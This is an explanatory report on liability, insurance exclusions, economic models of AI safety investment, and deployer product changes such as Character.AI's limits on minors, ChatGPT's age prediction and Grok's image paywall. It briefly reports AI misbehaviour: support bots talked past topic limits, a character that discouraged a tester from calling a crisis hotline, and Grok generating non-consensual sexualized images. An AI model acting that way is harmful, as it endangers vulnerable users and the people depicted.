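Anthropic and OpenAI both cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The example shop would pay about $24,000 a year for Claude Fable 5.2, or about $300 for Claude Haiku 5.5. If a fault in the model cost the shop $100,000, it could recover at most that year's fees. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt C$812, which is more than the limit on Haiku. Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so the shop might recover less than the limit.

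The limit does not apply to indemnities, which each side owes the other. Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to what they or their users type, or to uses that break its policy. Suppose a visitor gets the shop's bot to write threatening messages to his former girlfriend, and she sues both companies. The shop would have to pay for its own defense and probably Anthropic's too, with no limit, although it may have paid only $300 for the model. It would not have to cover Anthropic to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

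OpenAI's customers take on more of the risk. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 requires the customer to cover claims related to its application, whether or not anyone broke a rule. It also makes the customer responsible for what people do through the application, as does the April 2026 edition for US government agencies. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version that took effect in January 2026 keeps the twelve-month limit and OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity.

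| Loss | Who bears it under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Tokens that freeloaders use | Shop |
| Charges that a thief runs up with the shop's key | Shop, unless the provider forgives them |
| Copyright suit over an answer | Provider, with exceptions |
| Trademark suit over an AI-written advertisement | Shop |
| Compensation for a wrong answer about refunds | Shop |
| Injury after a user breaks the usage policy | Shop, which may also have to cover the provider |

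A contract between the provider and the deployer can't stop an injured person from suing the provider, because she never signed it. It only determines whether the provider can then recover its losses from the deployer. A small deployer may be unable to pay, so the provider keeps some risk whatever the terms are.

The usage policies also make the shop responsible for policing its visitors. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if a user breaks the rules, and it accepts no liability for sales the customer loses during the suspension. Its customers must also warn users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from letting minors use the service without a parent's consent. A shop that takes these duties seriously will watch its bot more closely, but a shop can also copy the warning onto its website, do nothing else and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

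Many shops buy a finished bot from a vendor such as Sierra or eesel. If the vendor rents the model, it is the provider's customer, so it owes the provider the indemnity and receives the copyright protection. The shop gets that protection only if the vendor promises it separately. The vendor also has a strong incentive to pass its own duties on to the shop. A vendor that charges $299 a month would take a large risk by promising to pay for injuries.

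### Three exclusions for generative AI

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that US insurers can use. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three endorsements, or changes to a policy, that remove coverage for claims arising out of generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", lists them.

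| Form | Policy | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, for harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

With CG 40 48, a shop would still have cover if its bot gave advice that injured a customer, but not if the bot falsely accused someone of a crime. With CG 40 47, it would have no cover in either case. None of the forms would have made much difference to Air Canada, since Moffatt lost only money, and a general liability policy doesn't normally pay for purely financial losses. Businesses buy errors and omissions insurance for mistakes of that kind.

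ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a trained system that can create content or responses. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that represents policyholders, warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger the exclusions, and that it may not matter whether the business built the tool or rented it. If an employee used ChatGPT to draft the instructions for a ladder and a customer fell off it, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

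Some insurers go further. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies, which removes coverage for claims arising from any use or development of AI. According to Lathrop GPM, such exclusions can specifically include chatbot statements, so a company held liable for what its chatbot told a customer, as Air Canada was, could lose coverage under the policy most likely to pay.

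### How many insurers use them

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the three forms. In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, expected insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy. But she said that an insurer with harsh exclusions could lose customers, and that some insurers may prefer to charge more to cover AI.

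George Lewin-Smith made a much stronger prediction before the forms came into use, telling Big "I" that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. He co-founded Testudo, which sells insurance to companies that lose their AI coverage, so he benefits if people believe him. An insurer that asks a regulator for permission to use a form doesn't have to use it, and Lathrop GPM notes that the exclusions are not yet universal.

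An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses AI causes, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI" coverage. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers are narrowing this coverage by changing definitions and application questions as well as by adding explicit exclusions. A business may not notice the change until it makes a claim. Cyber insurance remains the most stable type of coverage, according to Fenwick, but it mainly pays for break-ins, data theft and fraud, so it may not help a shop whose chatbot gives dangerous advice.

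### Specialist policies

Testudo designed its policy for companies that use a vendor's generative AI, for example in a customer service bot. It covers bodily injury, property damage, defamation, infringement, accidental release of protected data, and other people's financial losses from a chatbot's mistakes. It would restore most of what CG 40 47 removes and add the sort of loss Moffatt suffered. It is a claims-made policy, which covers claims people bring while it is in force. A shop that cancels it may have no cover for a suit filed two years later.

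Testudo does not yet insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service, or modify a general model to make their own product. A shop with an ordinary support bot could apply, but a companion app built on a customized model probably could not, even though the app is more likely to face a claim over a death. Munich Re and Armilla also sell generative AI coverage. Fenwick describes such products as new and not yet widely used.

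Large companies can also set up a captive, an insurance company they own, to pay for losses that other insurers exclude. A captive spreads the cost over several years but keeps it within the same group of companies, so the owner still saves money by preventing accidents.

### Do insurers reward safeguards?

Insurance can encourage safety if insurers charge careful firms less. Suppose an insured shop's bot leads to claims averaging $10,000 a year, and a $3,000 filter would halve that. If the insurer cut the premium by $5,000, the shop would gain $2,000 by installing the filter. If the premium stayed the same, the shop would spend $3,000 and save nothing, while the insurer would keep the savings from lower claims.

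To offer the discount, the insurer has to know whether the filter exists and how well it works. Testudo advertises that it requires no invasive or time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less information about which customers are careful. Testudo also offers reports on a company's exposure to AI lawsuits, which may help it charge more for risky uses, even if they don't help it charge less for good filters.

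Fenwick reports that other insurers are applying extra scrutiny and charging higher premiums, and Lathrop GPM advises companies to strengthen human oversight of AI before they renew their cover. Neither firm describes a discount for a particular safeguard. An exclusion doesn't reward safeguards at all, because a shop with excellent filters loses its cover just as a shop without filters does.

Insurers have several reasons to withdraw. A study by Gallagher, an insurance broker, found almost eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. Copyright claims, which providers' indemnities mainly address, made up only 11.2% of the cases. Fenwick adds that insurers find AI systems opaque, have trouble predicting losses and fear that many customers could suffer the same loss at once.

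Insurers have good reason to fear many claims at once when thousands of shops rent the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total. If the shops' accidents are unrelated, it will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If every accident comes from the same fault in the model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 shops will claim in the same year, for $100 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second.

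Withdrawing insurance coverage can make a deployer more careful, because the deployer then has to pay for its own accidents. The effect is much weaker for a firm with few assets, which can go bankrupt instead of paying, leaving the victim with the loss.

### A model of one provider and several deployers

Tsoy's model of an AI market can show how much a deployer's spending on safety changes when the deployer bears more of the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then bargains with each deployer over the fee. Each deployer then decides how much extra training to buy, and finally the deployers compete for customers.

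The deployer's accident cost per unit sold is *b / x^β*, where *x* is the total amount of safety training, counted in examples. To maximize its profit, the deployer chooses the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*A × b / x^β + λ × x*

The first part is the profit it loses to accidents, and the second is what the training costs. The best amount is

*x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

| Symbol | Meaning |
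|---|---|
| *b* | The penalty for unsafe behavior: accident cost per unit sold when *x* is 1 |
| *β* | How quickly accidents become rarer as training increases |
| *A* | How much profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit rises by $1 |
| *λ* | The cost of one more training example |

If *β* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *bA/λ*. Suppose *bA* is $4 million and each example costs $4. The deployer will want 1,000 examples, which cost $4,000 and leave $4,000 of accident losses. If the penalty *b* doubles, the deployer will want 1,414 examples, or 41% more, and accidents will fall by 29%. Halving accidents would require quadrupling the penalty.

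The same formula can give a rough idea of how insurance affects safety. If an insurer pays half of every accident cost and charges a premium that doesn't depend on safety, the deployer bears half the penalty. The deployer will then want only 707 examples instead of 1,000, and accidents will become 41% more common. If an exclusion later ends the insurance, the deployer will want 1,000 again.

### Why competing deployers may spend more than suits the industry

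When a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals, the deployer counts them as a gain, but much of that gain is the rivals' loss. Competing deployers therefore spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole.

The size of the effect depends on how many deployers there are and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With ten deployers and a similarity of 0.5, *A* is four times as high for a competing firm as it would be for the industry acting together. If *β* is 1, each deployer therefore aims for twice as much training as the industry would choose. With only two deployers, each aims for about 15% more.

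More competition does not necessarily make each product safer. In a market of a given size, extra rivals leave each deployer with fewer sales to cover the cost of training. With similarity held constant, each of ten deployers aims for a third less training than each of two would. The amount the industry prefers falls even faster, so the gap between the two amounts grows.

### Why the provider may spend too little

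The provider trains the model once, and every deployer benefits. But the provider has already paid for the training when it negotiates fees. If it and each deployer have equal bargaining power, it collects at most half of what the training saves them, so it does less training than would maximize the industry's profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

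General training is also less useful to a travel agency than training on its own customers' questions. Suppose 10,000 of the provider's examples help each deployer as much as 100 of the deployer's own. Tsoy's formula gives this result when *ρ*, which measures how well the training transfers, is 0.5. If the provider and deployers have equal bargaining power and each deployer pays a fixed fee on top of computing costs, the provider would buy only a quarter of the training that is best for the industry. In a market of ten deployers with a similarity of 0.5, a fee per token would reduce that to about a sixth, because it also raises the deployers' costs.

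This shortfall may waste money without making the products less safe. A deployer that wants 1,000 examples and gets the equivalent of 100 from the provider buys the other 900 itself. If the provider's share rises to 200, it buys 800. The total grows only once the provider supplies more than 1,000, when deployers buy nothing and the safety of every product depends on the provider.

In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the deployers pay for accidents, but Tsoy also considers making the provider pay. If a regulator merely moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the amount of safety training doesn't change. The provider raises its fees enough to cover the new cost, and everyone's profit stays the same. If so, the indemnities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms may matter less for safety than the total the two sides have to pay. But the result depends on both sides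 being able to pay and on their negotiating the terms, which a small shop signing standard terms never does. If a shop indemnified the provider but couldn't afford the damages, part of the loss would fall on people who can't prevent it.

### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what customers gain from buying the product, but not the harm accidents do to them. An extension adds that harm, which can lower the best amount of training. Safer AI is cheaper for deployers to use, so they sell more of it, and higher sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If most accidents are avoidable, the best amount of training rises instead.

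Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as training data grows. Those assumptions may suit rude answers or wrong advice about a booking, but not a rare conversation that ends in a death. In the main model, Tsoy also assumes that deployers are identical and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In the basic model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), one provider and one deployer agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then raises the product's safety from zero, and the deployer can raise it further. Safer products bring in more money, but each improvement costs more than the last.

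In an example where the provider and deployer split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.50. A regulator then requires the deployer, but not the provider, to reach at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The provider knows the deployer must meet this requirement regardless, so it contributes nothing and still collects half the revenue.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
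|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Safety falls only slightly here, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would also reduce it, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by almost a quarter. In a larger example with three deployers, a rule that applied only to deployers made two of the three products less safe.

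The last row of the table shows the second finding of Laufer and colleagues. A strict rule for both firms doubles safety and raises both firms' profits. Each firm gains when the other does more for safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The rule makes both promises binding. That may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation, although in this model the firms gain only because customers pay more for a safer product.

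In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. Their model does include bargaining, but the firms agree on how to split revenue before either one invests, so the provider keeps its share even if it does less work. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider's training, so a provider that leaves more work to deployers can't charge them as much.

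The effect of a minimum safety standard depends on the deployer's costs. Without a standard, the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the provider has done. If the provider does less, the product becomes less safe and earns less, which gives the provider a reason not to cut back. A minimum weakens that reason because it forces the deployer to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, every example costs the deployer the same, so the deployer fills the gap even without a standard, and a minimum below the level it would reach anyway changes nothing.

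Real contracts fit neither model exactly. Anthropic and OpenAI can both change their published prices at short notice, so a shop's payments are not fixed before the provider invests, which is closer to Tsoy's assumption. But a shop can't always fill a gap at a steady price. It can cheaply write better instructions and screen conversations, but it can't put a probe inside a model it rents. For harms that depend on the model's inner workings, Laufer and colleagues' account is probably more accurate.

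This result is a reason for caution about laws such as California's SB 243, which places its duties on the operators of companion chatbots. If an operator rents its model from a provider and the law sets a standard slightly below what good products already meet, the provider could leave more of the safety work to the operator. The EU's new liability directive carries less of this risk because it can make both firms liable.

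## What deployers have changed in their products

Contracts and insurance determine who pays for misuse, but deployers can also change their products to reduce the cost. Since 2025, they have narrowed what support bots will discuss, dropped free trials, kept minors out of some chats and started charging for a previously free image editor. Such changes can reduce harm, reduce only the firm's costs, shift losses to someone else, or cut off some users' access. Many have more than one of these effects, so the table lists the main one for each.

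| Change | Date | Main effect | Evidence of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic limits and token caps on support bots | Spring 2026 | Reduces the bill | Expert opinion only |
| Cheaper models at Character.AI | 2025–2026 | Reduces the bill | Complaints from users |
| End of free trials at some startups | By May 2026 | Withdraws the free product | Slower growth, no figure |
| Risk checks at sign-up | By May 2026 | Reduces the bill | Better conversion at one firm |
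| Payment during use | Proposed in May 2026 | Moves the cost to the customer | None yet |
| Character.AI's limits on minors | October 2025 onward | Withdraws the main product from minors | Revenue kept growing |
| ChatGPT's parental controls and age prediction | September 2025 onward | Reduces harm, if they work | Outside tests found missed alerts |
| Subscribers-only image editing by Grok on X | January 2026 | Withdraws the tool from free users | Fewer explicit images, no figure |

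### Support bots with narrower jobs

Most changes to support bots followed embarrassment rather than a lawsuit or a large bill. After the March 2026 posts, Chipotle blocked the coding tool that ran on its bot. Amazon's bot still wrote code when CIO.com tested it in April. According to The Information, Gap's bot already had topic limits, but somebody got around them with prompts.

Such limits fail partly because many are only written instructions to the model. In *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, Nik Kale compares these instructions to a velvet rope, because a visitor can get past them with ordinary conversation. A separate filter is harder to bypass this way, but it will also refuse some real customers.

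Suppose a filter stops all of the example shop's off-purpose conversations but also refuses 1% of its 95,000 ordinary ones. On Claude Fable 5.2, the shop saves $500 a month on output and turns away 950 customers. The filter loses money if a refused customer is worth more than 53 cents to the shop on average. On Gemini 3.8 Flash at the introductory price, the break-even point is 5 cents.

A cap on the length of each answer can raise the bill, because visitors can split a long request into parts. Without a cap, the shop's off-purpose visitors each get 2,500 tokens in a single answer, which costs $551 a month on Fable 5.2, including input. If a 500-token cap makes each visitor take five turns instead, the model processes the earlier conversation again on every turn, and the monthly cost rises to $976. A cap on the whole conversation avoids this, but it cuts off customers with complicated problems.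 Kale recommends tracking the tokens each session uses and flagging sessions that don't look like support requests.

These caps mainly protect the shop's budget. A topic limit can also reduce harm, depending on the topic. Blocking a spaghetti recipe only saves a few tokens, but Glean's bot answered requests for medical and legal advice about a guest injured at a party, and a bad answer to those could hurt someone.

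### Smaller models

Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO.com that companies should replace general models with small ones built for a narrow subject, such as the ingredients in a food company's products. A company can run such a model on its own servers and lock it down, though Leggett calls this the most expensive approach. Renting a cheap general model costs far less, but it may still write code for anyone who asks.

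Character.AI tried to save money on models more than once. After its 2024 deal with Google, it stopped building its own models and switched to open-source ones, which Futurism says may have saved it money. In spring 2026 it replaced several models that users liked with a set called PipSqueak 2. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users had praised two of the old chat styles, Soft Launch for natural conversation and Roar for short replies. Users complained about the change, but the company kept its retirement date of May 8.

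According to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, a feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew about 1,000 comments, almost all of them negative. But Character.AI had also added advertisements, stricter filters, usage limits and age checks at about the same time, so the anger can't be attributed to the model alone. The savings also weren't enough. Koebler reports that the company said in court that making the product cheaper to run did not work.

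### Trials, risk scores and payment by the second

In May 2026 Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that free trials were fast becoming too expensive for AI startups. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking* (Roberts, 2026) reports that some startups had already ended theirs, which made it harder to win new customers and slowed their growth. Amazon's cloud service was still giving new customers free credit in July.

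Whether a firm should end its free trial depends on how well it can keep abusers out. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, uses $5 of computing a month and stays for a year, so the firm earns $180 before the cost of acquiring that subscriber. If abuse raises that cost to $500, as it did at one startup Stripe cites, the firm loses $320 per subscriber and would do better without the trial. If a filter lowers the cost to $75, the firm makes $105 and should keep the trial.

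Stripe's filter scores each sign-up by its internet address, email domain and device. The voice company ElevenLabs and the app builder Lovable use it. Roberts also describes a more radical idea, in which customers pay for computing with a digital currency as they use it. Stripe and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are backing systems for this. Customers could no longer run up a bill and disappear, but honest customers would pay for every failed attempt and every agent left running by mistake.

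### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats, the app's main attraction, for users under 18 by November 25. This removed minors' access to the chats without making the chats themselves safer. Fortune (2025) reports that minors could chat for two hours a day at first, with the limit falling over the following weeks, and that the company was introducing age checks. Minors could still make videos and stories.

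By then Megan Garcia's lawsuit had been running for a year. Three more suits followed in fall 2025, and Mashable reports that safety testers had recorded hundreds of instances of grooming and sexual exploitation on accounts registered to minors. Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, according to Futurism. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told Mashable that the decision was not a response to specific safety concerns.

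The change put some of Character.AI's business at risk. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that about 10% of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, and that the company expected to end 2025 with revenue running at $50 million a year. Anand accepted that "some users will churn", according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*.

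Character.ai's revenue kept rising and had reached $5.3 million a month by August 2026, with almost half coming from advertising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from a sworn declaration by the new chief executive, Colin Adams. Advertising had brought in only $0.5 million in July 2025, so its growth may have hidden a loss of revenue from minors.

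The minors may not have been profitable. Adams counted about 12 million monthly users. Computing cost the company about $7 million a month in 2026, or 58 cents per user, while August's revenue was 44 cents per user. If two million minors had cost and earned as much per person as everyone else, losing them would have saved the company almost $300,000 a month. The estimate is rough because some of the computing had other purposes and minors may have used the app more or less than adults did.

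Nobody has published a count of harm before and after the change. The number of users is also unclear. Coinlive put it above 28 million while eWeek put it at 20 million, and Adams did not say when he measured his 12 million. Dataconomy reports that the app's under-18 audience fell noticeably after some earlier safety steps. That could mean fewer children were at risk, or that more of them were lying about their age.

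Adams said in the declaration that the restrictions took several months and ended minors' access to open-ended chats. The next owner will decide what happens next, within any terms the bankruptcy court sets. State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and chatbots that pose as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Adams said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer was committed to upholding the app's safety standards.

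### ChatGPT guesses its users' ages

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off its memory and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress.

OpenAI also announced that month that it would estimate users' ages and might ask some users for identification. It called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The company began using age prediction on January 20, 2026. A model estimates age from signals such as how old the account is, when the user is active and what age the user gave. If the model's estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for minors, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

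OpenAI said it wanted to protect teenagers and to "treat adults like adults". Age prediction also had commercial value, because the company was planning an adult mode that would include erotica and needed to keep minors out of it.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began moving young users into a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company tries to enroll them automatically. In late 2026, the age prediction system could still move an adult's account into the teen version if a new prediction suggested that the owner was a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also says that accounts the company treats as under 18 get no advertisements.

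Giving up advertising and paying for age checks both cost money, so deployers can't have made these changes to cut their computing bills, though they could have made them to limit future damages. OpenAI has given no error rate for its predictions, and outside tests are discouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teen version often failed to refer a teenager in crisis to help. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test in which two of four parents with linked accounts got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Neither result shows how many real teenagers the changes have helped.

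### Grok's paywall

On January 9, 2026, xAI stopped letting most X users generate or edit images by writing to Grok on the platform. Only paying subscribers still could. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualized images an hour. The Internet Watch Foundation had also found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. The British government then told Ofcom to consider every option, including an effective ban, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

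xAI gave no real explanation, and Reuters' request for comment received what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), published the same day, reported that the separate Grok app still made images for people who paid nothing.

A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes from Grok after xAI limited image generation on X to paid users, but gave no number. A decline in Grok's public posts on X would not show whether people were making fewer deepfakes in the app. Regulators in Britain, the EU and India said the paywall did not go far enough, according to Smartprix's *xAI Limits Grok Image Generation on X to Paid Users* (2026).

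A paywall can discourage some abusers who are able to pay. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, points out that only people who give full account and payment details keep access. Those details make users easier to trace and easier for xAI to sue. But the paywall did not make the tool itself safer when subscribers used it. On January 14, X said it had also stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. This changed the tool's design, though it is unclear how well the block has held.

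### Did costs cause the changes?

A firm that changes its product after a lawsuit may be responding to the suit, press coverage, a new law or its own ethical concerns. The timing of the change can't show which of these caused it, but comparing firms or products that faced different pressures sometimes can.

The evidence that cost drove companies to change their products is strongest for free trials. People also abuse trials of ordinary software, which cost almost nothing to provide, but Roberts's examples of firms giving up trials are all AI startups. Cost seems to be the only plausible explanation for the difference, since nobody sued these firms over their trials and few people outside the industry had heard of the problem. However, most of the evidence comes from Stripe, which sells a remedy for trial abuse.

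On January 9, xAI restricted Grok's image editing on X but left it free in the separate app. The most likely cause is pressure from journalists and regulators, who could see the images on X because they were public. Pressure from the two groups came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Neither saving money nor protecting victims explains the difference, because an image presumably cost about as much to make in either place and could do as much harm.

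Chipotle acted quickly after the viral posts about its bot and Amazon did not, so embarrassment alone was not enough to force a change. Amazon sells computing to other companies, so it may have worried less than Chipotle about giving away coding help.

The cause of Character.AI's decision is much harder to identify. Garcia had sued a year earlier, so her suit alone did not bring about the ban. In October 2025 the company faced several new suits, critical press coverage and questions from regulators, and its chief executive had taken over only in June. California had also just passed its companion-chatbot law. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes the company's approach to safety as deeply reactive in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Her investigation had found characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis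 hotline. That history makes outside pressure a more plausible cause than the company's own values, but doesn't show which pressure mattered.

Smaller companion apps offer a partial comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the developers of two, OpenCharacter and AICHIKI. AICHIKI had raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but one of the developers said that stronger age verification would only drive users away. These apps faced the same upcoming laws but received far less public attention. They may also have had too little money to be worth suing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fear of damages from that of fear of publicity.

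A firm can also exclude minors without being sued first. Anthropic already required users of its Claude app to be at least 18 when Garcia filed her case. That may reflect its values, but Anthropic also earns most of its money from large customers, so it had less to lose by excluding minors.

ChatGPT's parental controls came so soon after the Raines' suit that the suit probably affected at least their timing. The teen version arrived a year later, when lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). By then OpenAI had reason to expect that some law would require such protections anyway.

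The cause of a product change is clearest when a court case ends in an agreement to make it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit how minors use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). The settlement required Meta to make these changes, though it might have made some of them eventually anyway.

### Where saving money makes a product safer

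Long conversations are expensive and can also be dangerous. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a support bot, the model processes 1,280 input tokens on the first turn and 550 more on each turn than on the one before. A conversation of 120 turns then takes about 4.1 million input tokens, while four conversations of 30 turns take 1.1 million, so capping conversations at 30 turns cuts the input by 73%. The saving is smaller if the firm stores earlier text cheaply or drops old messages from the model's input, but the cap would still end some conversations before the safeguards weaken. It would also cut off some users who are getting useful help, so a well-designed product would direct a distressed user to another source of support before closing the chat.

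Sign-up checks can also save money while reducing harm. A narrow model that covers ingredients and little else can do the same, because it can't write code for freeloaders or give much dangerous advice.

### Where the cheaper choice is riskier

Advertising gives a firm a reason to keep people talking. Rijo, citing Adams's declaration, reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of 120 minutes a day in the app. OpenCharacter's users averaged about 30 minutes, but the most active 1% spent three or four hours. OpenCharacter's developer told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "all the incentives are there" to design for more time. In its complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing.

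More time in the app does not guarantee more profit. Character.AI earned about 44 cents a month from someone who might chat for 60 hours, and spent more than that on computing. If computing gets cheaper, long chats could become profitable. A firm that now has a financial reason to cap them would then lose that reason, even if the chats were just as risky.

A cheaper model that is worse at following instructions may also be easier to persuade to break its rules, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, misbehaved less often in automated tests than two larger ones. It also released Haiku 4.5 with lighter protections against weapons misuse, because a less capable model is less dangerous in that area. Deployers can't tell whether a cheap or an expensive model is safer for their purpose without testing both. Character.AI published no comparison of how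 well PipSqueak 2 and its predecessors resisted misuse.

A firm that adds a paywall can earn money from abuse. Suppose 1,000 people use a free image editor to make fake nude images of strangers, and 100 of them subscribe for $10 a month when the firm starts charging. The firm stops paying for the other 900 abusers' images and collects $1,000 a month from the subscribers. If those 100 had been making most of the images, the number of victims could fall by much less than 90%. Blocking the edits would protect more people, but the firm would lose the $1,000 a month.

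### Who pays for caution

Age prediction can misclassify a very large number of adults. Suppose 10% of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would put 90 million minors and 45 million adults into the teen version, so a third of the people there would be adults. It would also miss 10 million minors. A setting that labels fewer users as minors might catch only 70% of minors and misjudge 2% of adults. That would put 18 million adults in the teen version and leave 30 million minors in the adult version.

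These rates are invented, but adults did complain soon after the system started. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes adults stuck in the teen version who objected to giving more personal details to leave it. They can prove their age with a live selfie or an identity document through the company Persona, and in Italy they may need both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. In late 2026, a fault also made the verification option appear on some phones whose owners couldn't use it.

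Users who never upload a document still give up some privacy, because the system looks at the general topics of their conversations and the times of day they are active. They can avoid that analysis by verifying through Persona, which requires an image of their face or a document.

Character.AI's users face a different privacy risk, since their private chats may now pass to a company they have never heard of. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's first offer, for $10 million, depended on a court order transferring users' chats to it without asking them again. The winning bid covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International.

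Excluding minors can also harm them. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents Garcia, warned about suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on Character.AI's chatbots. It also noted that the features encouraging this dependence remained in place for adults.

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them well. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues that governments should make age checks compulsory. Compulsory checks would stop lax apps from winning the users that stricter apps turn away. But they would also make every adult prove their age to protect a minority of users, and teenagers with little privacy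 at home might lose a place to ask questions they can't ask their families.
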